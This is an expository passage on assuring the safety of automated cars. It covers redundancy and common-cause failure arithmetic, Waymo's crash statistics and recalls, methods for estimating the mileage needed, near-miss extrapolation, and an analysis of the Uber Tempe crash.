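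A city car is much harder to guard. If a guard checks the planned path against the car's list of detected objects, it will miss any pedestrian the detector missed, so it needs its own way of perceiving the street. A conventional guard might connect a radar to the emergency brake, as some driver-assistance systems do. That would be simple enough to assure, but it would brake late and hard and would not cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. A guard with learned perception could act earlier and more smoothly, but its network would need its own safety case.

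They propose using both. They compare eight architectures, and all those they rate as assured end in a conventional backup guard. In the more elaborate ones, separate learned perception systems contribute to one model of the surroundings, and a safety checker uses that model to correct dangerous plans before the backup has to act. For example, if the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety checker could treat the object as an unknown obstruction and change lanes early enough that the backup doesn't need to brake hard. The learned parts then have to support only the modest claim that emergency interventions are rare enough for people to tolerate.

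This division of labour is persuasive where a good enough backup exists, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not show that one exists for pedestrians in a city. A backup that brakes for any solid object would have the same trouble predicting movement as a detector that looks for every obstacle.

They suggest simplifying the guard's task by dividing the operating domain into "micro-ODDs", each narrow enough for a specialised conventional guard to cover. Forward radar with emergency braking might be enough in dense traffic. On a fast road, cameras with non-learned processing could see further ahead and slow the car. Another assured component would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard. They think this selection is simple enough to need little or no machine learning. That may be true on a motorway, but a city street can change from a traffic jam to a school crossing within a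 few metres.

Some designers rely on comparison instead. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), several learned perception models run side by side while a monitor compares their outputs against thresholds from the hazard analysis. The system fuses the outputs that pass and has a separate perception path as a fallback. Such a monitor is good at detecting one model that disagrees with the rest, but it can't detect the error if all the models miss the same pedestrian, because their outputs agree.

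Every guard also needs a safe action to take. In BMW's example product, the car hands over to the driver and, if the driver does not respond, makes a controlled stop in its lane. That is reasonable in a motorway jam. A driverless car that stops in a city junction may block an ambulance, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. The stop can also fail for the same reason as the function it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that loses steering control on a slippery road and falls back on its brakes, which are also less effective on that surface. They treat frequent stops as a safety matter in themselves, and describe a team that analyses every stop across the fleet and shuts the system down on stretches of road where stops cluster. There is still no widely accepted architecture that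 keeps a driverless car both safe and available in complex surroundings, as Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues observed in *The Safety Shell* (2023).

### Whether the channels fail together

The voting arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently, and a small departure from independence greatly increases the failure rate. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures are common-cause failures, which defeat all three channels at once. These occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million encounters. The remaining failures are independent and add 3 × 0.00095², or about 2.7 in a million, so the voted system fails about 53 times in a million instead of 3.

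| Share of failures common to all channels | Voted failures per million | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | about 330 times |
| 1% | 13 | 77 times |
| 5% | 53 | 19 times |
| 25% | 252 | 4 times |
| 60% | 600 | 1.7 times |

Adding a fourth channel with the same weakness would not prevent any of the 50 shared failures. These failures are also hard to observe, since a team would see only one in every 20,000 encounters on average. Werling and colleagues mention models that include such a shared fraction, but note that the fraction is difficult to estimate from such rare events.

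In this simple model, the shared fraction roughly equals the correlation between two channels' errors, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Gottschalk and colleagues measured that correlation for pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Networks with the same training data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training data, a different architecture and different starting weights lowered the correlation only to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. When they trained two networks to avoid each other's mistakes, the correlation could drop below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to about 72%.

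Giving the networks different inputs helped more. Networks that viewed three-dimensional digits from different angles had an average correlation of about 0.25. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a car with several sensors, but a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. The networks also made mistakes on roughly 10% to 30% of images, and nobody can safely extrapolate from those to the rare mistakes of a production system. The experiments do show that separate training sets, which BMW's example partly relies on, are weak evidence of independence.

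Separately written versions of conventional software can also fail on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote many versions of a program, and at least two versions failed together on 429 test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Using different agents and programming languages did not reliably produce different failures.

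Real sensors also share weaknesses. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar algorithms sometimes both have difficulty separating a stationary object from its background. A calibration fault can misplace detected objects while each sensor still appears to work normally, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and frozen or delayed data can disrupt sensor fusion in a similar way.

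Software that combines sensor readings can discard a correct one. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) describes a simulated crash in which the driver-assistance program Openpilot prioritized a wrong camera reading and ignored an accurate radar reading that would have prevented the collision. A comparable failure occurred on a real road in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking a bicycle, although its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so the tracking software never established where she was going.

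### How designers answer

The usual reply is that different sensors fail for different physical reasons. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which sets out the approach of the driving-technology company Mobileye, requires only "approximate" independence. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the argument is that it makes cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. This is plausible, though the approximation has to be close. If 5% of failures are shared, two channels miss the same pedestrian about 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

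In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye said it was also developing two completely separate self-driving systems. For decisions with more than two options, where three systems might give three different answers, Mobileye replaces voting with a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The car follows the primary system if the guardian accepts its output and otherwise follows the fallback. If each part fails independently once in 1,000 times, the combination fails about 3 times in a million, the same rate as two-out-of-three voting. This design resolves disagreements but does not address failures that the parts share.

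Some dependence between failures does little harm. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) simulated cars whose driving decisions failed 100 to 1,000 times more often after a perception failure. This had limited effect on accidents because perception seldom failed. However, the modellers chose those rates themselves, and a developer of automated cars for cities still has to demonstrate that perception seldom fails.

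Testing cannot easily settle whether the channels are independent enough. Suppose a developer wants to show that two channels fail together at most one time in a million, but tests each channel only to a failure rate of one in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the correlation between failures would have to be no higher than about 0.001. Even if the true correlation were zero, showing that it is within this limit would take roughly 3 to 14 million test images, depending on the confidence required. Testing the combined system directly would take 3 to 9 million, so voting would not reduce the amount of test data needed.

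A developer therefore has to use knowledge of what makes the channels fail to argue that they fail independently, as BMW does when it puts speed into its diagram. This works best where the list of shared causes is short, as it is likely to be in a slow motorway jam in dry weather. Bloomfield and Rushby expect some city scenes to be hard for every channel, and they expect developers to keep finding new ones. They mention a San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi, and they doubt that any training set would have included such a scene.

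The third sensor in a voting scheme may also be too weak to help. *TransCAR* (2023) found that the radar missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians in the training part of nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. That radar had a narrow vertical field of view, and a better-placed one might do well. But if a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and the radar misses 78%, two-out-of-three voting misses about 1.6 in 1,000 even if the sensors fail independently, which is worse than using the camera alone. For this reason, *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers instead of the number of sensors. Letting any single sensor trigger the brakes would cut the misses to less than one in a million, but then every false detection by any of the three would stop the car.

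## The view that the driving record should carry the argument

Some people think that once a fleet has driven far enough without human drivers, its safety case should rest mainly on its crash count. Arguments about shared failures and backup sensors are ways to predict how often a car will hit someone, but by then anyone can count the crashes. On this view, reasoning about networks, data sets and voting matters only because it helped to produce a car that rarely crashes.

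Counting crashes has advantages over counting errors on test images. In the worked example of the pedestrian detector, the estimated failure rate was too low because the team had too few images of rainy nights and none of reflective clothing. A car in service encounters rainy nights and roadworkers in reflective clothing as often as they occur on its routes, so nobody needs to know P_ODD to weight the results. The count includes crashes caused by failures that no engineer imagined and by failures that several sensors share. It leaves out missed detections that the car's tracking software or a guard made up for.

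Airbags are a useful precedent because no analysis of an inflator could have shown whether they would save more people than they killed. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write that early designs endangered some occupants, and cite an estimate of 320 deaths from airbag deployment by 2009. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives between 1975 and 2017.

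### The Waymo record

Nearly all the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage. NHTSA requires every operator to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies with the mix for human drivers. This comparison doesn't require mileage, but it can't show whether any fleet crashes less often.

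By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo compares them with human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because drivers don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police.

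| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals follow from roughly 183, 80 and 3 Waymo crashes, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rate is known exactly. They account for random variation in the crash counts but not for errors in the comparison, such as an incorrect adjustment for unreported crashes.

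Waymo cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, which is enough to establish a large reduction overall but too few to compare cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crash in 8.6 million miles, but average human drivers would have had only about 1.9, with a 15% chance of none. Some crash types are also too rare to judge. Waymo cars had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, and that difference could be luck. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, so its headline figures do not give a separate death rate.

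In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

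Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from IIHS, uses the crash reports that companies filed from July 2021 to December 2024. For each incident, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered yes or possibly for 22% of incidents. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction is between about 59% and 75%. Like any such study, this one had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

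The measured benefit in any one city depends heavily on the comparison. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found a 35% reduction in San Francisco, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of crash, and IIHS did not weight its human rate towards the busier neighbourhoods. Both figures still show robotaxis crashing less than human drivers, and an overall reduction of about two-thirds in an independent study is strong evidence that they do.

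In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues for acting on such numbers. Slotkin thinks people compare robotaxis with an idealised version of their own driving, and that the resulting delay leads to deaths. One example is the December 2025 power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars sent confirmation requests to remote staff faster than the staff could answer, and several sat blinking at the same junctions. The company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without a crash or an injury. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers.

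Slotkin adds the condition that the results must hold as the fleets grow. The power cut is a reason to take this condition seriously, because a single cause stopped many cars at once and the stoppage did not show up in any crash rate.

### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a failure in every kilometre, and what happens in one kilometre does not affect the next. The chance that it drives n kilometres without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an assessor needs a distance so long that a car with rate p would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure:

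e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ p ≈ 3 ÷ p

If human drivers average 3.85 million km between collisions, an automated car has to drive about three times as far, or 11.6 million km, without a collision to show that it is at least as good. Gottschalk and colleagues note that 99.99% confidence requires about nine times the human average.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), writing for RAND, made this arithmetic famous by applying it to deaths. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have needed to drive 275 million miles without a death. That target looked out of reach, since Google's test cars had driven only 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. Waymo's total for June 2026 is almost exactly 275 million miles.

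A single failure makes the required distance much longer. The assessor then needs a distance n over which a car with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of one failure or none. Solving e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05 gives n ≈ 4.74 ÷ p.

| Failures seen | Distance needed | Collisions (million km) | Deaths at the 2016 report's rate (million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ p | 12 | 275 |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ p | 18 | 435 |
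| 2 | 6.30 ÷ p | 24 | 578 |
| 3 | 7.75 ÷ p | 30 | 711 |

A car can also fail the rule even when it is safer than the target. A car twice as safe as the target has only a 22% chance of driving 3 ÷ p without a failure, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Small improvements take even more driving to prove. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's figure of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement in the death rate. Waymo's record is convincing at a few hundred million miles because the reductions are large and the outcomes, mostly injuries and airbag deployments, are fairly common.

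Deaths are still the hardest outcome to assess from the driving record. At the 2024 American rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is about 250 million miles with no death, or 395 million with one. The national rate is also a rough comparison for city taxis, since it includes freeways and rural roads.

### Learning from near misses

A safety case can rely on less driving if it uses events that happen more often than crashes. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to plan sea walls, estimates how often something will exceed a level that nobody has yet observed. For example, ten years of tide records can give an estimate of the worst flood in a hundred years. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) applied the theory to cars in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*.

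They needed an equivalent of the water level. One candidate is the brake threat number, the deceleration a car needs to avoid a collision as a share of what its brakes can deliver. At 1, braking can only just prevent the crash. Engineers pick a threshold u, collect the moments that exceed it, and fit a curve to the excesses. The estimated rate of reaching 1 is then:

(rate of exceeding u) × (1 + ξ(1 − u) ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

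Here σ sets how spread out the near misses are, and ξ sets how quickly the tail of the curve falls off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car exceeds u = 0.5 a hundred times in 250,000 km and σ is 0.08. If ξ is close to zero, the formula gives one unavoidable collision every 1.3 million km. If ξ is 0.1, it gives one every 320,000 km, and if ξ is −0.1, one every 45 million km. All three curves put between 35 and 39 of the hundred near misses above 0.58, so it would be hard to tell from the data which curve is right. The method reports confidence intervals that widen the further it extrapolates, and here they would have to be very wide.

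Tests on real driving data were encouraging within a narrow scope. In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung estimated rear-end collisions from a 250,000 km field trial with human drivers, and the estimates were reasonable compared with crash statistics. In *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung (2017) reports that measures of when a crash becomes unavoidable worked better than measures of time to the crash. The choice of threshold also changed the conclusions. When the fit used only the most extreme events, the drivers looked significantly better than average, which Åsljung attributed to their training as test drivers. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to set the threshold, using field data from Volvo Cars.

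The most important assumption is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that this assumption is likely to fail in the rare, difficult cases. For example, a car that detects a pedestrian but brakes late produces a near miss, and repeated near misses are a warning. If the pedestrian detector never detects the person, the car calculates no threat and its log shows nothing unusual until the impact. Near misses are therefore good evidence about following distances and braking but poor evidence about blind spots in perception.

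### Adding prior confidence

Engineers who have analysed and tested a car usually have some confidence in it before it goes into service. Bayesian inference lets them combine that confidence with the driving record, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could defend such a list. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) and its predecessor, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. The assessor gives a probability θ that the car meets an engineering goal ε, a failure rate lower than the one to be demonstrated. The method then uses the set of probabilities that is least favourable to the car while still consistent with that judgement.

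If there has been no fatality, the least favourable set puts every good car exactly at ε and every bad car just above p. Reaching confidence c then takes about:

n = ln( c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ) ) ÷ (p − ε)

If p is the 2016 death rate, ε is a tenth of that rate, and the required confidence is 95%, an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 76 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million given by the 3 ÷ p rule. An assessor who starts out only 50% sure needs 300 million, and one who is already 95% sure needs no driving evidence.

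One death sharply increases the mileage required. The least favourable set then makes the good cars almost perfect, and an almost perfect car would hardly ever have caused the death that occurred, so the car being assessed is more likely to be a bad one. To limit this effect, the method needs a floor, a failure rate below which no car could go. With a floor at one-thousandth of p, the assessor who needed 76 million miles without a death needs about 700 million with one.

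The saving is therefore real, but it depends on θ. Before a fleet has a driving record, θ can only come from analysis of the design, the data and the tests, which this view was meant to make unnecessary.

### What two recalls reveal about the average

In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars twice on the same day, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Some had driven into closed freeway lanes, and some had not stayed stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Days earlier, California had barred the robotaxis from its freeways, and state officials had called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says three had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car holding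 back traffic. Waymo had already issued a recall in June because cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

The crash rates do not reflect any of this. Waymo said it knew of no collision or injury connected with the closed lanes, and the human benchmark it uses for comparison excludes freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by Waymo researchers, provides a benchmark that includes them.

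The school bus failures are a clearer test, because they happened on the ordinary streets that the comparison covers. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that the company updated its software and recalled 3,067 vehicles. Violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, which Chen (2026) also reports in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents in the inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

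If a car had struck a child, the fleet's injury rate would have risen from about 0.675 to 0.678 crashes per million miles. An advocate of the record can fairly reply that no car did, that human drivers also pass stopped buses, and that a fault that injures nobody over such distances is a small part of the total risk. This reply addresses total harm well, but it is a poor answer to a parent in Austin or to an assessor who has to decide whether the car can handle a known hazard. People found the fault by watching for a particular violation, and the crash rate would have stayed low whether or not Waymo fixed it.

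### Updates

A driving record is evidence about the software that produced it. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, says that driving the required distance before every release does not scale.

Supporters of this view can reply that the reductions have lasted. Researchers at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes after 7.1 million miles, and the reduction was 82% after 271.3 million. That is good evidence about the company's process for making and checking changes, even if it proves little about the next change.

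A big fleet can also recheck a release quickly for common outcomes. Waymo added roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or about half a million a day. If a new release kept the current injury rate, the fleet could show within about three days that it still had fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about a month without a single case, and for deaths well over a year, by which time the company would have changed the software again. During that time, passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk of a bad release. Åsljung's 2022 thesis therefore proposes a monitor that applies extreme value theory to near misses across a fleet. In a simulated case, it substantially reduced the risk from an unsafe release compared with waiting for crashes.

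### New cities

Miles driven in one place are weak evidence of safety in another, and a company could collect easy miles on empty roads. Crash risk can also change as a fleet's driving area shifts within a city. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's early test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole, but after the commercial launch, the human crash rate in the places where its cars drove was more than 30% above the county's. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the fleet drives only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, and the company notes that the cities where it operates get no appreciable snow.

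The record in new cities is somewhat reassuring. IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate, but over few miles, and Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there and 87% fewer in Atlanta. Repeated success in new cities is a reason to expect it in the next similar one. Insurers formalise this with credibility weighting, in which the estimate for a new city starts close to the experience elsewhere and moves towards the city's own record as the miles build up. Somebody still has to judge which cities are similar, since a good record in Phoenix is little evidence of how the system would perform in Oslo in January.

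### Rare severe crashes

Deaths are too rare to give a reliable rate, so advocates of the record estimate it from injuries and airbag deployments. This is reasonable for human drivers, because their ratio of severe to minor crashes is fairly stable. A learned system might have a different ratio. It could avoid nearly all the minor crashes that inattention causes and still, very occasionally, hit someone at full speed because it never detected them. Waymo's record contains roughly three serious crashes, which is evidence against a large problem of this kind but cannot rule out a rare one, particularly if it depends on one of the many unusual triggering conditions that a city can produce.

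### The first release

A fleet has no driving record on its first day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues accept that developers must then rely entirely on predictions from testing. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide, before deployment, whether a release is safe enough.

Supporters of this view can point to the step-by-step expansion that Burton and Herd suggest, and add safety drivers and a small fleet at the start. These measures limit the harm from a wrong prediction. They also reduce what the first safety argument has to show, since ten cars at low speed need less justification than a thousand on a freeway. But the first trip without a safety driver still needs an argument that doesn't come from driverless miles, and so does each expansion into conditions the fleet has not driven in.

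## Whether open traffic or the AI is the source of the doubt

Before a car's first driverless trip, its developers need to specify what it must do in traffic. For example, they cannot argue that a pedestrian detector is good enough until they have decided what it must detect and how soon. Nobody has completed such a specification for a city. Some safety engineers attribute this to open traffic, where almost anything can turn up, and expect the same difficulty with any technology that replaces a driver. Others agree about the traffic but think that machine learning adds a separate problem. The answer affects how developers should divide their effort between studying streets and studying neural networks.

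### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) identify three causes of the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they manage to specify.

One source of doubt is the environment. Road users in a city vary in shape, speed and ability, and traffic keeps changing as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt to automated cars. For instance, if pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop, more of them may step out in front of one. Even a specification that was complete at release would therefore become outdated.

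Another source of doubt is the complexity of the system. An automated car driving in a city needs several kinds of sensor to compensate for one another's weaknesses, so engineers also have to specify what the car does when the sensors' readings conflict.

The last source of doubt is the transfer of decisions from people to the machine. A driver-assistance system can leave the hard cases to the driver, but a driverless car must respond to every situation, including those where no action is completely safe. Some of those responses used to depend on a driver's sense of what was lawful or decent.

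Changing streets and transferred decisions would cause trouble even if engineers had written every line of the car's software by hand.

### From a missed pedestrian to a requirement

A team can set rules for borderline cases of "pedestrian", for instance by counting a person pushing a bicycle, though new cases keep appearing. Even a perfect definition would not settle which mistakes matter. Missing a person on the pavement 80 metres away usually does no harm, but missing the same person 15 metres ahead in the lane may kill them. A late detection leaves too little room to brake, and an error in position can make a person in the road appear to be on the pavement.

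Safety cases long had a hole at this point. Claims about the vehicle concerned crashes per million miles, claims about the detector concerned the percentage of objects it found, and little connected the two. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, offer a template for the connection. They start from a hazardous situation on the road and work out which sequences of perception errors would turn it into a crash. For each situation they multiply three numbers:

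(how often the situation arises) × (chance of a dangerous sequence of errors in it) × (chance that the sequence ends in a crash)

The sum over all listed situations, plus a remainder for situations that nobody listed, gives an upper limit on crashes caused by misperception.

In the worked example, a car with a lidar detector running at ten frames a second approaches a stopped car at 40 km/h. Physics and simulation showed that interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames, makes a crash unavoidable in the worst case. The tracking software drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row, so the detector has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames for a crash to become unavoidable.

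On recordings from Karlsruhe, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error raised those rates to 6.7% and 11%. An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones. After weighting for how common crowded scenes are, Salay and colleagues calculate at most one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches.

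The team assumes one approach every 500 metres, which gives a limit of one crash per 5,000 km. That rate would be unacceptable in a real car, but much of it comes from cautious assumptions. The calculation puts a stopped car at every junction and counts every dangerous sequence as a crash. Nearly 90% of the total comes from crowded scenes, where the detector did slightly better but they had only 67 frames.

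The independence assumption errs in the other direction. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 10,000 were unusual in this way, the limit would double.

The example also shows why nobody can write a detector's requirements by looking at the detector alone. If the tracker dropped objects after three frames, eight misses would be enough for a crash. The requirements must cover more situations for pedestrians than for stopped cars, because pedestrians move and the danger depends on what they do next. Salay and colleagues cite earlier work that began with the rule that a car must stop when someone is using a pedestrian crossing, and derived a requirement to locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. That requirement is sensible for crossings, but it does not account for people who cross elsewhere.

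For the remainder, they suggest starting from a US government list of situations that lead to crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But the list describes how human drivers crash. An automated car may crash in ways no human driver would, and the other 0.6% does not include those.

### The case for blaming the traffic

*What's Really Different with AI?* is a position paper by Nolte, Salem and colleagues from TU Braunschweig and several German companies. It responds to safety researcher Philip Koopman's slogan that machine learning "breaks the Vee". The Vee is the traditional development process, in which engineers work down from broad requirements to detailed ones, then work back up, testing each level against its own requirements.

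Nolte and colleagues argue that some doubt about an automated car's safety would remain even without machine learning. Developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, whatever technology it uses. They also struggle to translate a safety target for the whole car into pass criteria for its parts, which is equally hard with conventional software.

They therefore want the analysis to begin with the car's behaviour. In their example, a car drives past a row of parked vehicles while a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The hazardous behaviour is following the lane too fast to stop in time, and engineers can identify this without considering sensors, networks or electronic faults. They then find a specification insufficiency, since nobody had specified that hidden areas may contain people. If learned models handle perception, the remedy also includes requiring labelled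 hidden areas in the training data.

As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose that someone could step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, and that the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². To stop in time, the car can drive at no more than about 32 km/h. A car with a perfect camera-based detector would need the same limit, because a camera can't see through a van.

Nolte and colleagues still attribute some problems to the AI, including the opacity of neural networks and their erratic responses to small changes in the input. Questions about class labels, or about how well a data set covers the possible inputs, arise only for learned models.

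They call their approach a starting point, and their case study is hypothetical and uses a hazard that every driving instructor knows. The case study demonstrates well how to trace a known hazard into data requirements, but it offers little help with finding an unknown one.

### Burton's answer

Burton also names the open environment as a cause of doubt, and Nolte and colleagues build on that account. Both sides accept that some doubt about the environment will always remain, that developers should write down their assumptions about it, and that someone must monitor the cars in service and correct those assumptions. Both also want a clearer link between the safety of the car and the scores of its parts.

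They differ over how much changes when a learned model replaces an unfinished specification. Burton and colleagues think machine learning only moves the problem of the semantic gap. A network can learn from examples what nobody can write down, so engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour, but they have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches an intention they never specified. Burton and colleagues describe a network that rates an object as 83% likely to be a pedestrian and, one frame later, with no difference that a person could see, as 26% likely to be a human and 67% likely to be a road sign. A more complete description of the street would not explain that change.

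Separating the two sources of doubt would require changing one factor at a time. Burton and McDermid in effect change the task, and judge that traffic-sign recognition with a speed-limit warning leaves less uncertainty than pedestrian recognition in cities. Learned models can do both tasks, so this supports the view that the surroundings matter a lot, although Burton and McDermid did not measure the difference. Testing the effect of the technique would mean comparing a learned pedestrian detector with an equally good hand-written one, but nobody has written such a detector by hand. Because developers turn to learning where rules fail, the hardest surroundings and the most opaque software tend to occur in the same cars, and the evidence cannot fully separate their effects.

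### The Tempe crash as a test

The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a useful test because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the software did from moment to moment.

The car was doing about 44 mph at night when its radar first detected the woman pushing a bicycle. The software kept changing its classification of her and never settled on "pedestrian". Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. It treated unknown objects, classed as "other", as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way.

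The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Another rule then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber's engineers did not want the car to brake violently for false alarms. In the terms of ISO 21448, with two additions, the failures sort roughly like this:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| The software never classified her as a pedestrian | Performance |
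| It had no goal of crossing the road to assign to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Specification |
| A change of class erased an object's past positions | Specification |
| "Other" objects counted as stationary | Specification |
| The car delayed emergency braking, and would not brake hard just to soften a crash | Specification |
| Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid radar interference | System design |
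| The operator was looking at a phone | Supervision |

Only the misclassification, presumably by a learned component, was a failure of learned performance. More of the failures were in the specification, but the failures depended on one another. The misclassification did more harm because the tracker erased an object's past positions when its class changed, and this erasure would have done little harm if the classes had been stable. The engineers specified the braking delay because they expected poor performance.

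Without that delay, the car would have hit at about 23 mph instead of 39 mph, by a rough calculation. This assumes braking at the system's own limit of 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the impact, with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed.

A person crossing away from a crosswalk was not unusual either. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators had met people crossing in this way, and their training prepared them for it. Uber knew about this behaviour but had not turned that knowledge into a requirement. This is good evidence for analysing behaviour first, as Nolte and colleagues recommend, but weaker evidence that open traffic cannot be fully specified, because Uber could have specified this case.

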